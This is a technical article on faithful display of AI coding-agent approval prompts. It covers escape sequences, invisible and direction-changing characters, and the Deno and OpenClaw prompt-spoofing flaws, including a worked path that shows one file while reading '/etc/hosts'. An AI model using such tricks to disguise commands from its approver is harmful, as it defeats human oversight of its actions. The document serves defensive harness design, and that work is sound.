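# How AI coding agents should display commands and file edits awaiting approval

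## Approval prompts and characters that a screen does not show

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by reading files, editing them and running commands on a real computer. The model only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, carries out the actions specified in that text and sends the results back to the model. Before some actions, the harness pauses and opens an approval prompt, a dialog in which a person sees the pending action and allows or denies it. When the action is a shell command, the pending command is the exact string that the harness will pass to the shell (the program, often bash, that interprets typed commands) if the person approves.

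How often a person sees an approval prompt depends on the settings. Claude Code, the harness that Anthropic builds for its Claude models, has a Manual mode that prompts before every file edit and every command outside a built-in read-only set. It now usually starts in Auto mode, in which a second model reviews most actions instead of the person. Codex, OpenAI's harness, has one policy that prompts before any command outside a trusted set, one that prompts only when the agent needs to leave its sandbox (the limits on what its commands can reach), and one that never prompts. So prompts have become rarer, but approving the wrong command can still do serious damage. Without a sandbox, a command that the person approves in Claude Code can write anywhere the person's own account can.

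Anthropic advises users to review commands before approving them. That only works if the displayed text matches the text that will run, and some characters make the two differ.

### From the model to the shell and the screen

Anthropic's *Bash tool*, the documentation for developers who write their own harness, shows a model reply containing a block that names the tool `bash` and has a `command` field with the value `ls *.py`, a command that lists the Python files in a folder. The block is in JSON, a text format for structured data that writes a newline as `\n` and can write any other character as a number. When the harness decodes the block, the command becomes a plain string, which may contain any character.

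The string then goes both to bash and to the screen, where the person reads it. Anthropic's sample code writes it to the input of a running bash process, followed by a newline and a second command that prints a random marker, so that the harness can tell where the output ends. Bash splits the string at the space, replaces `*.py` with the matching file names and starts `ls`. The sample code contains no approval prompt, because Anthropic leaves safety checks to the developer of the harness. A developer who adds a prompt writes separate code for it, and nothing in the exchange with the model ensures that this code displays what bash receives.

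Bash and the screen apply different rules to the same string. Quotation marks, semicolons and pipes change what bash does, but the screen just draws them. Characters that move the cursor or change the reading direction affect what the person sees, while bash mostly treats them as data. This difference doesn't matter for `ls *.py`, but a faithful display has to handle strings where it does. In such a display, different commands never look the same and nothing is left out without a mark.

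Many harnesses also have code that reads a command to decide whether it needs approval. Anthropic's sample includes a simple check, and its documentation describes a gap: given `cat data.txt|grep x`, the check keeps `data.txt|grep` together as one word, while bash treats the `|` as a pipe and starts two programs. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions drawn largely from building one desktop harness, allows a command to run without approval only if the checker models every character exactly as every supported shell would. Joshi's own harness does not yet meet this rule, which suggests how hard it is to make two programs interpret a string the same way.

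The harness also has no good reason to trust the string. Joshi treats a model's reply as "a request, not a decision", and counts web content, project files, extensions and text from other agents as untrusted too. The model writes the command after reading a repository, a web page or the output of a tool server (a program that offers the model extra tools), and any of these may contain text that somebody planted to change the model's behaviour. Anthropic calls this prompt injection. An attacker who succeeds at it can influence the pending command, including any odd characters in it. A model can also introduce an unusual space by accident when it copies a command from a web page.

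### Control characters and escape sequences

Computers store text as numbers. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard character set, calls each number a code point and provides 1,114,112 of them. A code point is usually written as "U+" followed by a hexadecimal number, so the letter `a` is U+0061. The Consortium classes most of the characters in a command as graphic characters: letters, digits, punctuation, symbols and spaces. Two other types cause most of the difficulty: format characters, which are invisible and affect neighbouring characters, and control characters, which instruct a device.

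Unicode has 65 control characters: the C0 group (U+0000 to U+001F), which includes tab, newline and ESC; DEL (U+007F); and the C1 group (U+0080 to U+009F). The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters* specifies a meaning for only ten of the 65 and generally leaves the rest to whichever application uses them.

A carriage return (U+000D), for example, moves a terminal's cursor to the start of the line without drawing anything. The command `echo done` therefore looks the same on screen with a carriage return at the end. Bash treats the carriage return as part of the last word, so `echo` receives five characters instead of four.

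ESC (U+001B) has wider effects because it changes the meaning of the characters after it. A series of characters that a terminal interprets as an instruction in this way is called an escape sequence. Unicode does not define where an escape sequence begins or ends. It represents ESC followed by a capital A as two code points, U+001B and U+0041, and only the software that uses the sequence can determine that the A is part of an instruction.

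ECMA-48, a standard for control functions, sets the rules for the most common kind of escape sequence. Dickey's extract from the standard, *ECMA-48*, gives the layout. For example, the sequence for bold red text is ESC followed by `[1;31m`.

| Part | Byte values (hexadecimal) | Characters | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introducer | 1B 5B, or the single byte 9B | ESC and an opening bracket | ESC `[` |
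| Parameter bytes, any number | 30 to 3F | digits and `: ; < = > ?` | `1;31` |
| Intermediate bytes, any number | 20 to 2F | space, and `!` to `/` | none |
| Final byte, exactly one | 40 to 7E | `@` to `~`, including all unaccented letters | `m` |

The final byte ends the sequence and, with any intermediate bytes, identifies the function. Here `m` sets the text style, `1` means bold and `31` means red. Other final bytes move the cursor or erase part of the screen. The single byte 9B is a C1 character that can replace ESC and the bracket. Not all terminals accept it, but a harness that searches only for ESC will miss it.

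Suppose this sequence comes directly before `hello` in `echo hello`. The terminal displays `echo hello` with the second word in bold red and does not show the sequence's seven characters. The terminal reads the semicolon in the sequence as a separator between two parameters, but bash reads an unquoted semicolon as the end of a command. Bash would therefore print a fragment of the sequence and then look for a program named `31mhello`. It would find none, and no harm would follow, but the person would have approved two commands that looked like one.

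### Invisible characters, reading direction and unusual spaces

Some characters are invisible even though no device treats them as commands. The zero-width space, U+200B, marks a place where a line may break, which is useful in languages such as Thai and Khmer that put no visible space between words. If one is inserted before the dot in `cat notes.txt`, the command looks unchanged, but `cat` searches for a file with a different name. The word joiner, U+2060, also has no width, and it prevents a line break. In Persian and several Indian scripts, some words can't be spelled or shaped correctly without the zero-width joiner and non-joiner. An invisible character in a command is unusual and worth showing, but it isn't proof of an attack, because these characters have legitimate uses.

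Bidirectional controls are also format characters. Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left, so text that mixes them with English needs rules for display order. The Consortium lists twelve characters that adjust that order. One of them, the right-to-left override (U+202E), forces the text after it to run from right to left. If the override comes before `abc` in `echo abc`, software that implements the rules displays `echo cba`. Bash still passes `echo` the override followed by `a`, `b` and `c`.

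Code can appear out of order on screen without any hidden control characters. *Unicode Source Code Handling* (Leroy and Davis, 2024), the Unicode Consortium's technical standard for displaying program code, gives an example of a loop written with ordinary Hebrew letters. It seems to run through the Hebrew alphabet from first letter to last, but the display rules have swapped the two ends of the range, and the loop never runs.

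A filter that looks for control and format characters misses unusual spaces, because Unicode classes them as graphic characters. The no-break space, U+00A0, has the same width as an ordinary space. Bash normally separates words at an ordinary space, a tab or a newline, but not at a no-break space. If the space in `ls *.py` is a no-break space, the command still looks right, but bash reads it as a single word and reports that it cannot find a command of that name.

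Visible characters can mislead as well. Leroy and Davis show a short C program that seems to fill a whole table with zeros but fills only the diagonal, because one `i` is a Cyrillic letter that looks the same.

### Terminals and editor panels

Which of these characters matter most depends on where the harness draws its prompt. A terminal receives text and display instructions in a single stream of characters. Ecma International, which publishes the ECMA-48 standard, describes control functions as intended for use embedded in character data. A harness in a terminal uses such instructions to draw the border, colours and highlighted "yes" of its own prompt. If it copies a pending command into the stream unchanged, the terminal cannot distinguish the harness's instructions from those in the command, so text inside the command can alter the question around it.

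An editor panel usually works differently. In editors such as VS Code the panel is built like a web page, with the command in one element and the buttons in others. Escape sequences have no force there. The bold-red sequence from earlier would show up as a stray `[1;31m`, which is ugly and informative. But the panel still draws nothing for a zero-width space, and it applies the bidirectional rules, which many terminals do not. Web pages also have a habit of their own: unless the developer sets a style that prevents it, they fold a newline into a space. Two commands on two lines, `echo one` and `echo two`, then appear as one line that would print three words. (A terminal window inside an editor is still a terminal and obeys escape sequences like any other.)

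File edits can hide the same problem in program code. In one of Leroy and Davis's examples, a C comment is followed by what looks like a safety check on the next line. The character between them is U+2028, a line separator that many editors display as a new line but the C compiler does not recognise as one. The compiler therefore treats the check as part of the comment and skips it. Leroy and Davis recommend that editors offer an option to show invisible characters, and they report that VS Code, since version 1.66, largely orders text by the structure of the code. An approval panel probably inherits that ordering only if its developers display the text with the editor's own code component rather than in a plain text box in a chat panel.

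### CWE-150, the general weakness

The terminal half of the problem is old and is listed in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of recurring software and hardware faults. MITRE's *CWE-150* describes a product that takes input from one component and passes it to another without neutralising the escape, meta or control sequences in it. For an approval prompt, the first component is the model, the product is the harness and the second component is the terminal. The entry also calls this weakness "ANSI injection", after the American standards body whose name is commonly used for these sequences.

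The consequences MITRE lists include changed colours, a moved cursor, a cleared screen, fake prompts and, on some terminals, code execution. In one documented case, a sequence that set the working directory could make a terminal look up an attacker's domain over the network, and so leak information. Merely drawing a harness's approval prompt can therefore have an effect before the person answers.

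People have known about the attack since at least 1994. MITRE revised the entry, CWE-150, in April 2026 to cover language models, whose output now routinely reaches terminals. MITRE rates keeping escape codes out of a model's vocabulary as a limited measure, since a model might still assemble a code from smaller pieces. Preventing the attack is therefore mainly up to the program that prints the text, which can remove the characters, show them as codes or refuse the command. CWE-150 does not cover zero-width characters or bidirectional controls, which are closer to CWE-451, the entry on interfaces that misrepresent important information to the user.

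One of MITRE's observed examples involves both weaknesses. A JavaScript-based application asked the user for permission to access a file, but its dialog removed escape sequences from the file name before showing it. The real name still contained them, so the user could read one name and grant access to a different file.

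## What a faithful display of a pending command requires

Like MITRE's file dialog, an approval prompt for a shell command can show the same text for two different strings. To define this failure exactly, we can treat the harness's display as a function D that takes the pending command, a string c, and produces the screen D(c).

"Screen" here means everything the person can look at before answering, including text they must scroll to or unfold. It also includes the harness's question and buttons, because an escape sequence in a command can alter those too. Two screens count as the same if a person reading at normal size could not tell them apart.

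A faithful display is then:

1. *distinct*: if c₁ and c₂ are different strings, D(c₁) and D(c₂) are different screens (mathematicians call such a function injective);
2. *complete*: every part of the command appears, or a mark shows that something is missing;
3. *readable*: a person who knows the shell can read the command from the screen without other tools.

A display can have one of these properties and lack another. A prompt that shows the first 60 characters of a command and then three dots, with no way to open the rest, is readable, and it is complete in the sense above because the dots mark the cut. But it is not distinct, because all longer commands that start with the same 60 characters look the same. A prompt that showed only a cryptographic fingerprint of the command, a string of digits that in practice differs for every text, would be distinct but would show none of the command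 itself.

A window of fixed size can show only a limited number of different pictures, but the number of possible commands is unlimited, so some different commands would look the same. To keep them distinct, the harness has to let the person scroll or expand the text, or refuse commands above some length.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) contains the closest published rule. The paper presents a gateway that shows approval cards on the user's phone. Different actions must produce different cards, and trusted code must generate everything on a card except one labelled box for the agent's own explanation. The card puts text values in quotation marks and states their type, so that the word "true" looks different from the logical value true. It shows unusual characters as codes.

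Their rule applies to a normalised record of the action, with email addresses in lower case, for example. Two requests that normalise to the same record can share a card, because the gateway executes the record. A harness that passes a string to bash needs a different screen for each different string, because bash receives the string itself.

Kodathala and colleagues checked distinctness with a property test, a program that generates many inputs and checks one rule on each. Random commands rarely differ by only a single invisible character, though, so such a test can easily miss the cases that matter. A stricter test reconstructs the command from what the terminal draws and compares it with the original. If two commands look identical on screen, the reconstruction must be wrong for at least one of them. This fits Joshi's general advice for faults in which two programs read the same text differently,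 which is to feed both the same generated inputs and compare the results. Readability has to be tested with people, because no program can settle it in this way.

### Display, binding and understanding

Binding is the guarantee that what runs after approval is the string the person approved. A harness that displayed a command perfectly and then ran a different one would violate it. Kodathala and colleagues treat binding and display as separate properties, and their formal proofs about binding assume that the cards are already distinct.

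A faithful display also does not show the person what a command will do. Wang (2026) gives a harmless example in *Approval Laundering*. A developer approves `git commit -m "wip"`, which saves a set of changes to a project's history. The project contains a hook (a script that Git runs automatically before each commit) that adds every changed file to the commit. In nine of 20 runs with Claude Code, the commit included an edit that the approval did not cover, and in eight of those nine, the command matched the approved one character for character. Changing how the prompt displayed the command's text would not have revealed the hook.

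### Hard cases

Syntax colouring is mostly harmless because it leaves the characters unchanged. A harness may draw program names in one colour and quoted text in another, but two commands that looked different before still look different. This is true only if all the colour comes from the harness. If escape sequences in the command also reach the terminal, a red `hello` could come from the harness's colouring or from characters that the person cannot see. Some people cannot see the colours, so colour should never be the only difference between the displays of two commands.

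Line wrapping can make two different commands look the same. Suppose the prompt is just wide enough for `echo one`, and the pending command is `echo one echo two`. The harness breaks the line at the second space and draws `echo one` above `echo two`. A command with a real newline in place of that space produces the same two rows. Bash prints `one echo two` for the first command, but prints `one` and `two` on separate lines for the second. This is the reverse of the web-panel fault that displays a newline as a space. A small marker at each newline, or at each wrapped row, is enough to distinguish the two commands.

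The display should make trailing spaces visible because they can change what a command does. Bash ignores a space at the end of `echo done`, but a space after a backslash matters. Suppose a command has two lines, `echo one \` and then `two`. A backslash at the very end of a line joins it to the next, so bash prints `one two`. If a space follows the backslash, the backslash applies to the space instead, so bash prints `one` and then looks for a program called `two`.

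It is easier to require that different command strings look different on screen, even when bash treats them the same, than to reveal only the spaces that matter. To identify those spaces, a harness would have to interpret every command exactly as bash does, which is also what makes permission checks difficult. A shaded background behind the command is enough to show where it ends.

Tabs are similar. A tab normally moves the terminal's cursor to the next fixed stop, and the stops are eight columns apart. If the command starts at the left edge, `echo "a b"` looks the same whether the gap between the letters is a space or a tab, but bash prints a different character in each case. The difference can matter when a command writes a file. For example, Make, a common program for building software, traditionally requires a tab rather than spaces at the start of each command line in its instruction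 files.

Look-alike letters are harder to handle, because every character is visible. If the font draws a Cyrillic letter and a Latin one identically, two different commands can look the same on screen. Joshi leaves open whether a harness should normalise such letters by replacing them with standard ones. Doing this only in the displayed copy would be worse, because the commands would then look the same in every font. Showing a code for the unexpected letter would distinguish the commands, but it would make them harder to read for people whose file names are in Cyrillic.

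A hex dump is distinct and complete, so it solves all of these problems, but almost nobody can read it. It writes each byte of the command as two hexadecimal digits, so `ls *.py` becomes `6c 73 20 2a 2e 70 79`. Someone asked to approve a 200-character command in this form will either decode it with another tool or, more likely, approve it without reading it. A harness should therefore show ordinary characters as themselves and use codes only for the exceptions.

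### Calls for faithful approval views

The hex dump also shows why the term "byte-faithful" needs care. Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, calls for byte-faithful approval views of tool metadata, the names and descriptions a tool server gives its tools. A harness shows this metadata to the user for approval and also passes it to the model. With one of the eight techniques Rashidi tested, planted text reached the model but did not appear in the approval view.

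In that test, "human review" was simulated entirely by a program that deleted invisible characters from the metadata and checked whether the planted text was still there. The result therefore largely follows from how Rashidi built the simulated view, and it doesn't measure how often a person would notice the other seven techniques. Rashidi presents the counts as a lower bound on what a minimally defended client would miss, not as an audit of any product.

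Rashidi would let a harness either draw a visible placeholder for a character it cannot display or refuse to show the text until somebody has normalised it. A placeholder alone meets only half of the definition above. It makes the display complete, because the person sees that something is there, but if every such character gets the same empty box, two different commands can still look alike. Showing a code that identifies the character avoids this.

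Hidden or direction-changing characters can disguise a command. In the catalogue of design decisions, on the card about approval prompts (P7), Joshi's advice is to "show them as codes and scroll to the end". Scrolling is needed when a command is longer than the window, because the end may be the part that matters.

The evidence for this advice comes mainly from Crewroom, a harness that Joshi built. Joshi's notes list escaped characters among the things tested there, but do not mention scrolling. Joshi later assessed Crewroom against the whole catalogue but did not test P7, because the harness ran in a mode without approval prompts. The reasoning behind the advice makes sense, but nobody outside the project has repeated the tests.

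### From approval to display

Why should a harness owe the person a distinct display at all? The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Approval authorises a particular action only if the person could have seen which action it was.
2. If two commands produce the same screen, a person looking at that screen cannot see which of them is pending.
3. So approval of that screen does not settle which of the two commands the person authorised.

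The argument depends mostly on the premise about authorisation, which requires only that the person *could* have seen the action. Someone who presses "yes" without reading has still approved the command on the screen, much as someone who signs a contract unread has agreed to the terms on the page, but not to a clause that was left out. European payment rules already work on this principle. According to Kodathala and colleagues, the code that authorises a remote payment must be tied to the amount and the payee, and the payer must see both.

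If a harness treats a person's answer to a prompt as permission for a single command, the person must be able to identify that command. People can also authorise actions they haven't seen, for example by telling a harness to allow every `git` command, but in that case they are approving a rule, which they can read.

The premise about shared screens follows from the definition. The prompt can affect the person's answer only through the screen D(c), not through c itself. If D(c₁) = D(c₂), the person has no basis for answering differently, so someone who would want to allow c₁ and deny c₂ cannot do both, however carefully they read.

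The conclusion does not imply that either command is harmful, and the person would not care whether `echo done` ran with or without a trailing space. The practical reason to make even those strings look different is that a harness trying to skip unimportant differences would sometimes skip an important one.

### Inattentive readers and opaque commands

Many people do not read approval prompts closely, which may limit how much a precise display helps. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was still 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote. Knowing the risks didn't seem to help either. The share was 70% among those aware of security or privacy problems with agents, compared with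 43% among those who reported none.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, put similar questions to 107 practitioners, who could choose several answers. Only 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. Salerno and colleagues also cite a figure of 93% for the share of prompts that Claude Code users approve. (A high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention, since most commands may deserve approval.)

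These surveys rely on self-reports, so the true level of attention may well be lower. Still, the answers suggest that people check some requests more carefully than others. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect diffs, the line-by-line view of what changed in a file, less often approved destructive or privileged commands without close review. This is a correlation, but Wu and colleagues point out that a diff gives developers something concrete to check.

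So some people do read prompts, and they read most closely when the stakes are high. If the display is unfaithful, even these people cannot see a difference that is not on the screen, however carefully they read. A visible code in an otherwise familiar command might also look unexpected enough to make people check the request again, although neither survey tested this. Inattention is a good reason to show fewer prompts and make them easier to read, but not to make them less accurate.

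The reader of the display may also be another model, as in Claude Code's Auto mode. Kodathala and colleagues gave 15 language models harmful and harmless requests. The models refused 30% of the harmful ones when given only the agent's description, and 98% when given a card generated from the actual call. They also refused 16% of the harmless requests on the cards, mostly because they treated the test's placeholder text as suspect.

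A more serious objection is that the effect of a command matters more than its characters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports, 31 of which involve uninformative approval prompts. One of its examples is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains, so a person who sees the full command still doesn't know what they are approving.

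This is right, so a faithful display is not enough for an informed decision. It is still necessary, because anyone working out a command's effect, with or without a tool, has to start from the correct string. The harness can always show that string exactly, but it may be unable to fully predict the effect, which can depend on scripts, hooks and settings. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes prompts that describe consequences but also keeps the exact action on screen. The action must come from the program that monitors the agent, not from the agent's paraphrase, and the prompt must show where evidence about the consequences is missing.

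Showing only the details that seem important can also let attacks through. In a simulation by Kodathala and colleagues, 20% of attacks succeeded when the approver saw only the recipient and the amount, compared with 6% when the approver saw the full card. The researchers assumed the rates at which the simulated approver overlooked differences, so the direction of the result is more informative than its size.

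Adding a description of the effect beside the command therefore doesn't make the display any less distinct. The description cannot replace the command, because many commands fit one description. "List the Python files" would be a reasonable summary of `ls *.py`, but a model might write the same summary for the version with a no-break space, which bash cannot run.

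## Removing control sequences before display

Stripping deletes control sequences from a pending command before displaying it. This is the simplest way to stop the command from altering its own approval prompt. Stripping usually changes only the displayed copy, so the shell still receives the original.

Programs strip text in two ways. Character stripping deletes the control characters and keeps everything else. Sequence stripping finds and deletes each complete escape sequence, including any letters, digits and punctuation inside.

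Iddio's *Terminal Injection Prevention in Kubernetes Tooling* (2026) describes a character-stripping filter in Iddio's open-source gateway between AI agents and Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many servers. An operator approves some of the agents' requests in a terminal. The filter deletes every character numbered below 32, including ESC (27), and also deletes DEL (127). The sequence that clears the screen, ESC followed by `[2J`, then appears as a harmless `[2J`. Iddio considers this leftover text an advantage because it shows the operator that somebody put a sequence there.

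Iddio avoids sequence stripping because terminals have hundreds of sequences, many of them obscure, and code that tries to recognise them all tends to contain mistakes. Its own filter deletes only 33 of Unicode's 65 control characters. It misses the 32 in the C1 group, which include a one-character substitute for ESC and a bracket, because their numbers are above 127. One more condition would cover the group, and the filter in *atomcode-tuix 4.23.1*, a package for terminal interfaces on docs.rs, already covers it.

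Stripping whole control sequences leaves tidier text than stripping only control characters, but it also removes printable characters, which can matter a great deal in a permission prompt. For example, if ESC and `[2J` appear between `before` and `after`, character stripping leaves `before[2Jafter`, while sequence stripping leaves `beforeafter`, with three fewer printable characters.

### Deno's two permission flaws

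The clearest precedent is Deno, a runtime that runs JavaScript and TypeScript code. A program running in Deno needs the user's permission to read files, use the network or start other programs. If the user has not given permission in advance, Deno prints a prompt in the terminal and waits for a `y` or an `n`. The user is in much the same position as someone approving an action in an agent harness, because untrusted code has supplied part of the text and a single keypress decides what that code may do.

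GitLab's *CVE-2023-28446* (2023) records the earlier of two flaws in Deno's permission prompt. Deno did not filter escape sequences, so a malicious program could clear the first two lines of the prompt and put its own text there. According to JuliaLang's *Interactive `run` permission prompt spoofing via improper ANSI neutralization*, a copy of the full advisory, the program inserted the escape sequences through the line that begins "Requested by", where Deno names the function that made the request. A program could supply that name itself. GitLab's summary instead attributes the flaw to program names. In the advisory's demonstration, the prompt shows a request to run `echo`, which prints text, while the real request is for `cat`, which prints the contents of files.

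Deno released a fix in version 1.31.2 and began stripping control sequences. Between its fixes for the two flaws, Deno passed each piece of untrusted text through two filters. The first stripped whole sequences, and the second then deleted any remaining ASCII control characters.

Deno used an existing library to remove the sequences. The source code in docs.rs' *console_static_text 0.3.4* shows that the library feeds the text, one byte at a time, to a parser like those used in terminals. It marks each stretch as ordinary text or an escape sequence, then copies only the ordinary text. It does not check what a sequence would do or whether any terminal uses it.

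Both filters changed only the displayed text, and Deno went on granting permission for the original string. That difference became the second flaw, CVE-2024-27936. JuliaLang's *Deno's `deno_runtime` vulnerable to interactive permission prompt spoofing via improper ANSI stripping* gives an example in which a program asks to read a file whose path is `/tmp/hello`, then ESC, then `[/../../etc/hosts`. The parser divides the path according to the ECMA-48 layout:

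| Characters | Byte values (hexadecimal) | How the parser reads them | On screen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/tmp/hello` | 2F 74 6D 70 2F 68 65 6C 6C 6F | ordinary text | yes |
| ESC `[` | 1B 5B | introducer | no |
| `/../../` | 2F 2E 2E 2F 2E 2E 2F | intermediate bytes | no |
| `e` | 65 | final byte | no |
| `tc/hosts` | 74 63 2F 68 6F 73 74 73 | ordinary text | yes |

The range for intermediate bytes includes the full stop (2E) and the slash (2F), and a sequence may contain any number of intermediate bytes. The parser therefore treats all seven characters of `/../../` as part of the sequence and continues to the first possible final byte, the `e` in `etc`. The filter deletes ten characters in all, and the prompt shows `/tmp/hellotc/hosts`.

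Deno resolves the path differently. It treats ESC and the bracket as the last two characters of a folder name, and each `..` as "go up one folder". The first `..` leads from that folder back to `/tmp`, and the second leads from `/tmp` to the top of the file system. The path then continues to `/etc/hosts`, a system file that matches computer names to network addresses. So the user approves an unfamiliar file in the folder for temporary files, but the program can read a system file.

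The advisory calls the escape sequence "broken". It probably has no function in any terminal, but it fits the standard layout, so a terminal that follows the standard would hide the same ten characters if Deno printed them unfiltered. Stripping the sequence stops it from controlling the screen, which was the purpose of the 2023 fix, but the person still sees the same incomplete text that the terminal would have drawn.

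Character stripping would have worked better here because it would have shown `/tmp/hello[/../../etc/hosts`, from which a careful reader could work out the real destination. The display would still have been ambiguous, since a folder can actually be named `hello[`.

GitLab's *CVE-2024-27936* (2024) lists versions from 1.32.1 up to, but not including, 1.41.0 as affected and rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10. According to the note attached to the fix, Deno (2024) stopped stripping control characters because stripping prevents the user from seeing the full file name. Since then the prompt has shown each control character as a visible code, which Deno's 2025 code prints in bold white on red. The path above would read `/tmp/hello\u{1b}[/../../etc/hosts`. The advisory had instead suggested a prompt that names `/etc/hosts`. Deno's prompt shows every character of the request, but the user still has to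 follow the two `..` steps to work out which file it refers to.

### Tool titles in agents

Agents print untrusted text in terminals too. *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP*, an April 2025 report by the security company Trail of Bits, found that an early version of Claude Code (0.2.76) did not filter escape sequences in tool descriptions and outputs. Anthropic has since made Auto mode the usual starting mode and, in November 2026, added a setting that denies any tool call that would otherwise wait for a person's answer. These changes reduce how often a person depends on a prompt, but they don't show whether current versions filter escape sequences.

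A later case involved the approval prompt in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands on its user's computer. Part of OpenClaw uses the Agent Client Protocol (ACP), a standard for connecting agents to editors and other programs. Each approval request has a title, such as `exec: uname -a` for a command that prints details of the operating system. OSV's *GHSA-4hmj-39m8-jwc7* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes how these titles could carry escape sequences into the approval prompt and the permission log. NIST's *CVE-2026-35651*, the US government's record of the same flaw, classes it as CWE-150, the same MITRE weakness category as both Deno cases.

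The description in OSV lists 2026.3.25 as the first fixed version, but its machine-readable data lists 2026.3.28. Anyone checking an installation should use 2026.3.28.

Tests published by OpenClaw (2026) show that the fix both escapes and strips, at different points. When OpenClaw builds a title from a command, it escapes the control characters, so ESC becomes the four visible characters `\x1b`. The code that prompts the person for approval strips whole sequences from the titles it receives and shows a newline as `\n`. Suppose the command is `echo hello` with a sequence for bold text, ESC and `[1m`, before the second word. The person sees `exec: command: echo \x1b[1mhello` if OpenClaw builds the title, and `exec: echo hello` if the title arrives with the raw sequence still in it.

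Both escaping and stripping control sequences is a reasonable precaution. Once OpenClaw has turned ESC into a code, the later filter has nothing to strip, and the person sees the whole command. A title loses characters only if it arrives unescaped, which might happen when the client connects to an agent program other than OpenClaw's own. That route has the same weakness as Deno's 2023 fix, and OpenClaw could remove the weakness by escaping titles there too.

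In these tests, the code that asks the person for approval receives only the tool's name and the title, so the title is the only place the person can see a shell command. OSV's severity scores for OpenClaw, 4.3 on one version of the standard scale and 5.3 on the next, therefore look low beside the 8.8 for Deno. The Deno score is based on serious harm to secrecy, data and the running system, while the OpenClaw scores are based on only a limited effect on data. The assumption behind the Deno score seems closer to the truth when a prompt can authorise shell commands.

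OpenClaw's tests cover titles thinly, using the same sample string for both routes. Its tests for the details of linked documents are much more thorough and loop through all 65 control characters and two Unicode line separators. Applying the same loop to titles would take little work.

### What stripping does well

A filter that removes every control character from untrusted text, including the C1 group, prevents the effects that MITRE lists, because the terminal never receives an instruction. Any of the filters described here would make a harness that prints raw commands safer.

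Removing control sequences is also easy to implement. Iddio's filter is a loop with one condition, short enough to check by eye, and it needs no list of sequences. Removal also keeps the output readable. For example, seeing the codes for bold type in a tool description doesn't help a user choose between tools.

Many programs strip control sequences for reasons that have little to do with security. docs.rs' *Crate strip_ansi_escapes* describes a library for copying a program's output to a place that does not support escape sequences, such as a log file. Deno 2.8.3, released in 2026, still filters the output of users' programs, deleting sequences that clear the screen or move the cursor but keeping colours. Nobody grants a permission based on that output, so a few missing characters do little harm. For permission requests, Deno escapes control sequences instead of stripping them, and the same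 division seems right for a harness.

Colours need more care in an approval prompt than in ordinary output, because text in the same colour as the background is unreadable and the user could approve a command without seeing all of it. The atomcode-tuix package offers a version of its filter that keeps colour sequences on the grounds that they are "purely cosmetic", and they do not move the cursor or affect anything beyond the text. A harness should still remove any colours that came with the command before adding its own.

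Stripping control sequences from a log of build output can remove its colours without harm, but stripping them from a log of approvals can make the record misleading. Somebody may later use that log to find out what a person authorised, and a stripped entry for the Deno example would name a file that the program never read. Iddio applies its filter to the audit log as well as to the prompt. A logging library whose code appears on Searchfox, a site for searching source code, escapes the characters instead, and describes this as a defence against terminal injection. Its log entries are safe to open in a terminal and still show what the program wrote.

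Some labels identify what the person is approving, such as the file name in MITRE's example of a misleading dialog or the name of a tool server requesting access. Stripping control sequences is appropriate for labels that could change without affecting what the person agrees to.

### Why stripping fails for commands

The person authorises the pending command itself, so different commands must be displayed differently. No form of stripping can ensure this. Assuming that stripping leaves text unchanged once there is nothing more to delete, a command that contains control sequences looks the same as the command that remains after they are removed.

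1. Take any command c that contains something to delete. Then s(c) is shorter than c, so the two are different strings.
2. The string s(c) could itself be a pending command. It contains nothing to delete, so the person would see s(c) for that command too.
3. The different commands c and s(c) therefore produce the same screen.

For example, suppose ESC comes before the bracket in `echo [1mhello`. Character stripping deletes the ESC, so the command looks the same as one without it. In Bash, the command without ESC prints `[1mhello`, while the one with ESC prints `hello` in bold because the terminal treats ESC and `[1m` as a formatting instruction.

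Stripping also makes the display incomplete without marking where characters are missing. Some escape sequences, such as the one that sets a window's title, contain free text up to an end marker. Deno's 2026 output filter deletes that text with the rest of the sequence, and if the end marker is absent, it deletes everything to the end of the input. That is sensible for program output, but in an approval prompt the same rule could remove most of a command.

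Deleting newlines can misrepresent a command even when no attacker is involved. Iddio's filter and Deno's old prompt filter both delete newlines and tabs. This rarely matters for a file name, but agents often write multi-line commands. If a harness reused either filter, a command with `echo one` on one line and `echo two` on the next would appear as `echo oneecho two`. The person would see a single command that prints `oneecho two`, but Bash would run two commands. A harness can exempt newlines and tabs, but it has to choose the exemptions carefully. The library that Deno used also keeps carriage returns, and Deno was safe from their effect on the cursor only because its second filter deleted them.

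Extending the filter to invisible characters does not help much. Deleting a zero-width space from the displayed copy does not change what the user sees, so they still cannot tell that the command contains one. Deleting a right-to-left override helps a little, because the displayed letters return to the order in which bash receives them, but the user still does not know that the command that runs contains the override.

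### Stripping the executed copy as well

The Deno flaw came from showing one string and using another, so an obvious repair is to strip the command once, then show the result, s(c), to the person and pass the same string to bash.

This closes the gap. In Deno's case, the prompt would have shown `/tmp/hellotc/hosts`, and the user's "yes" would have covered only that path, so the program would have needed another approval to read `/etc/hosts`. The argument against stripping the display also no longer applies, because bash never receives c, even if the model writes it. As long as the filter removes everything that could hide or mislead, different strings that reach bash will look different.

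One pass of the filter is not always enough. If the filter finds sequences by pattern matching, deleting one sequence can join two fragments into a new one. Character stripping avoids this problem because deleting a character cannot create a new control character. A simple test for sequence stripping is to run the filter on its own output, which should come back unchanged.

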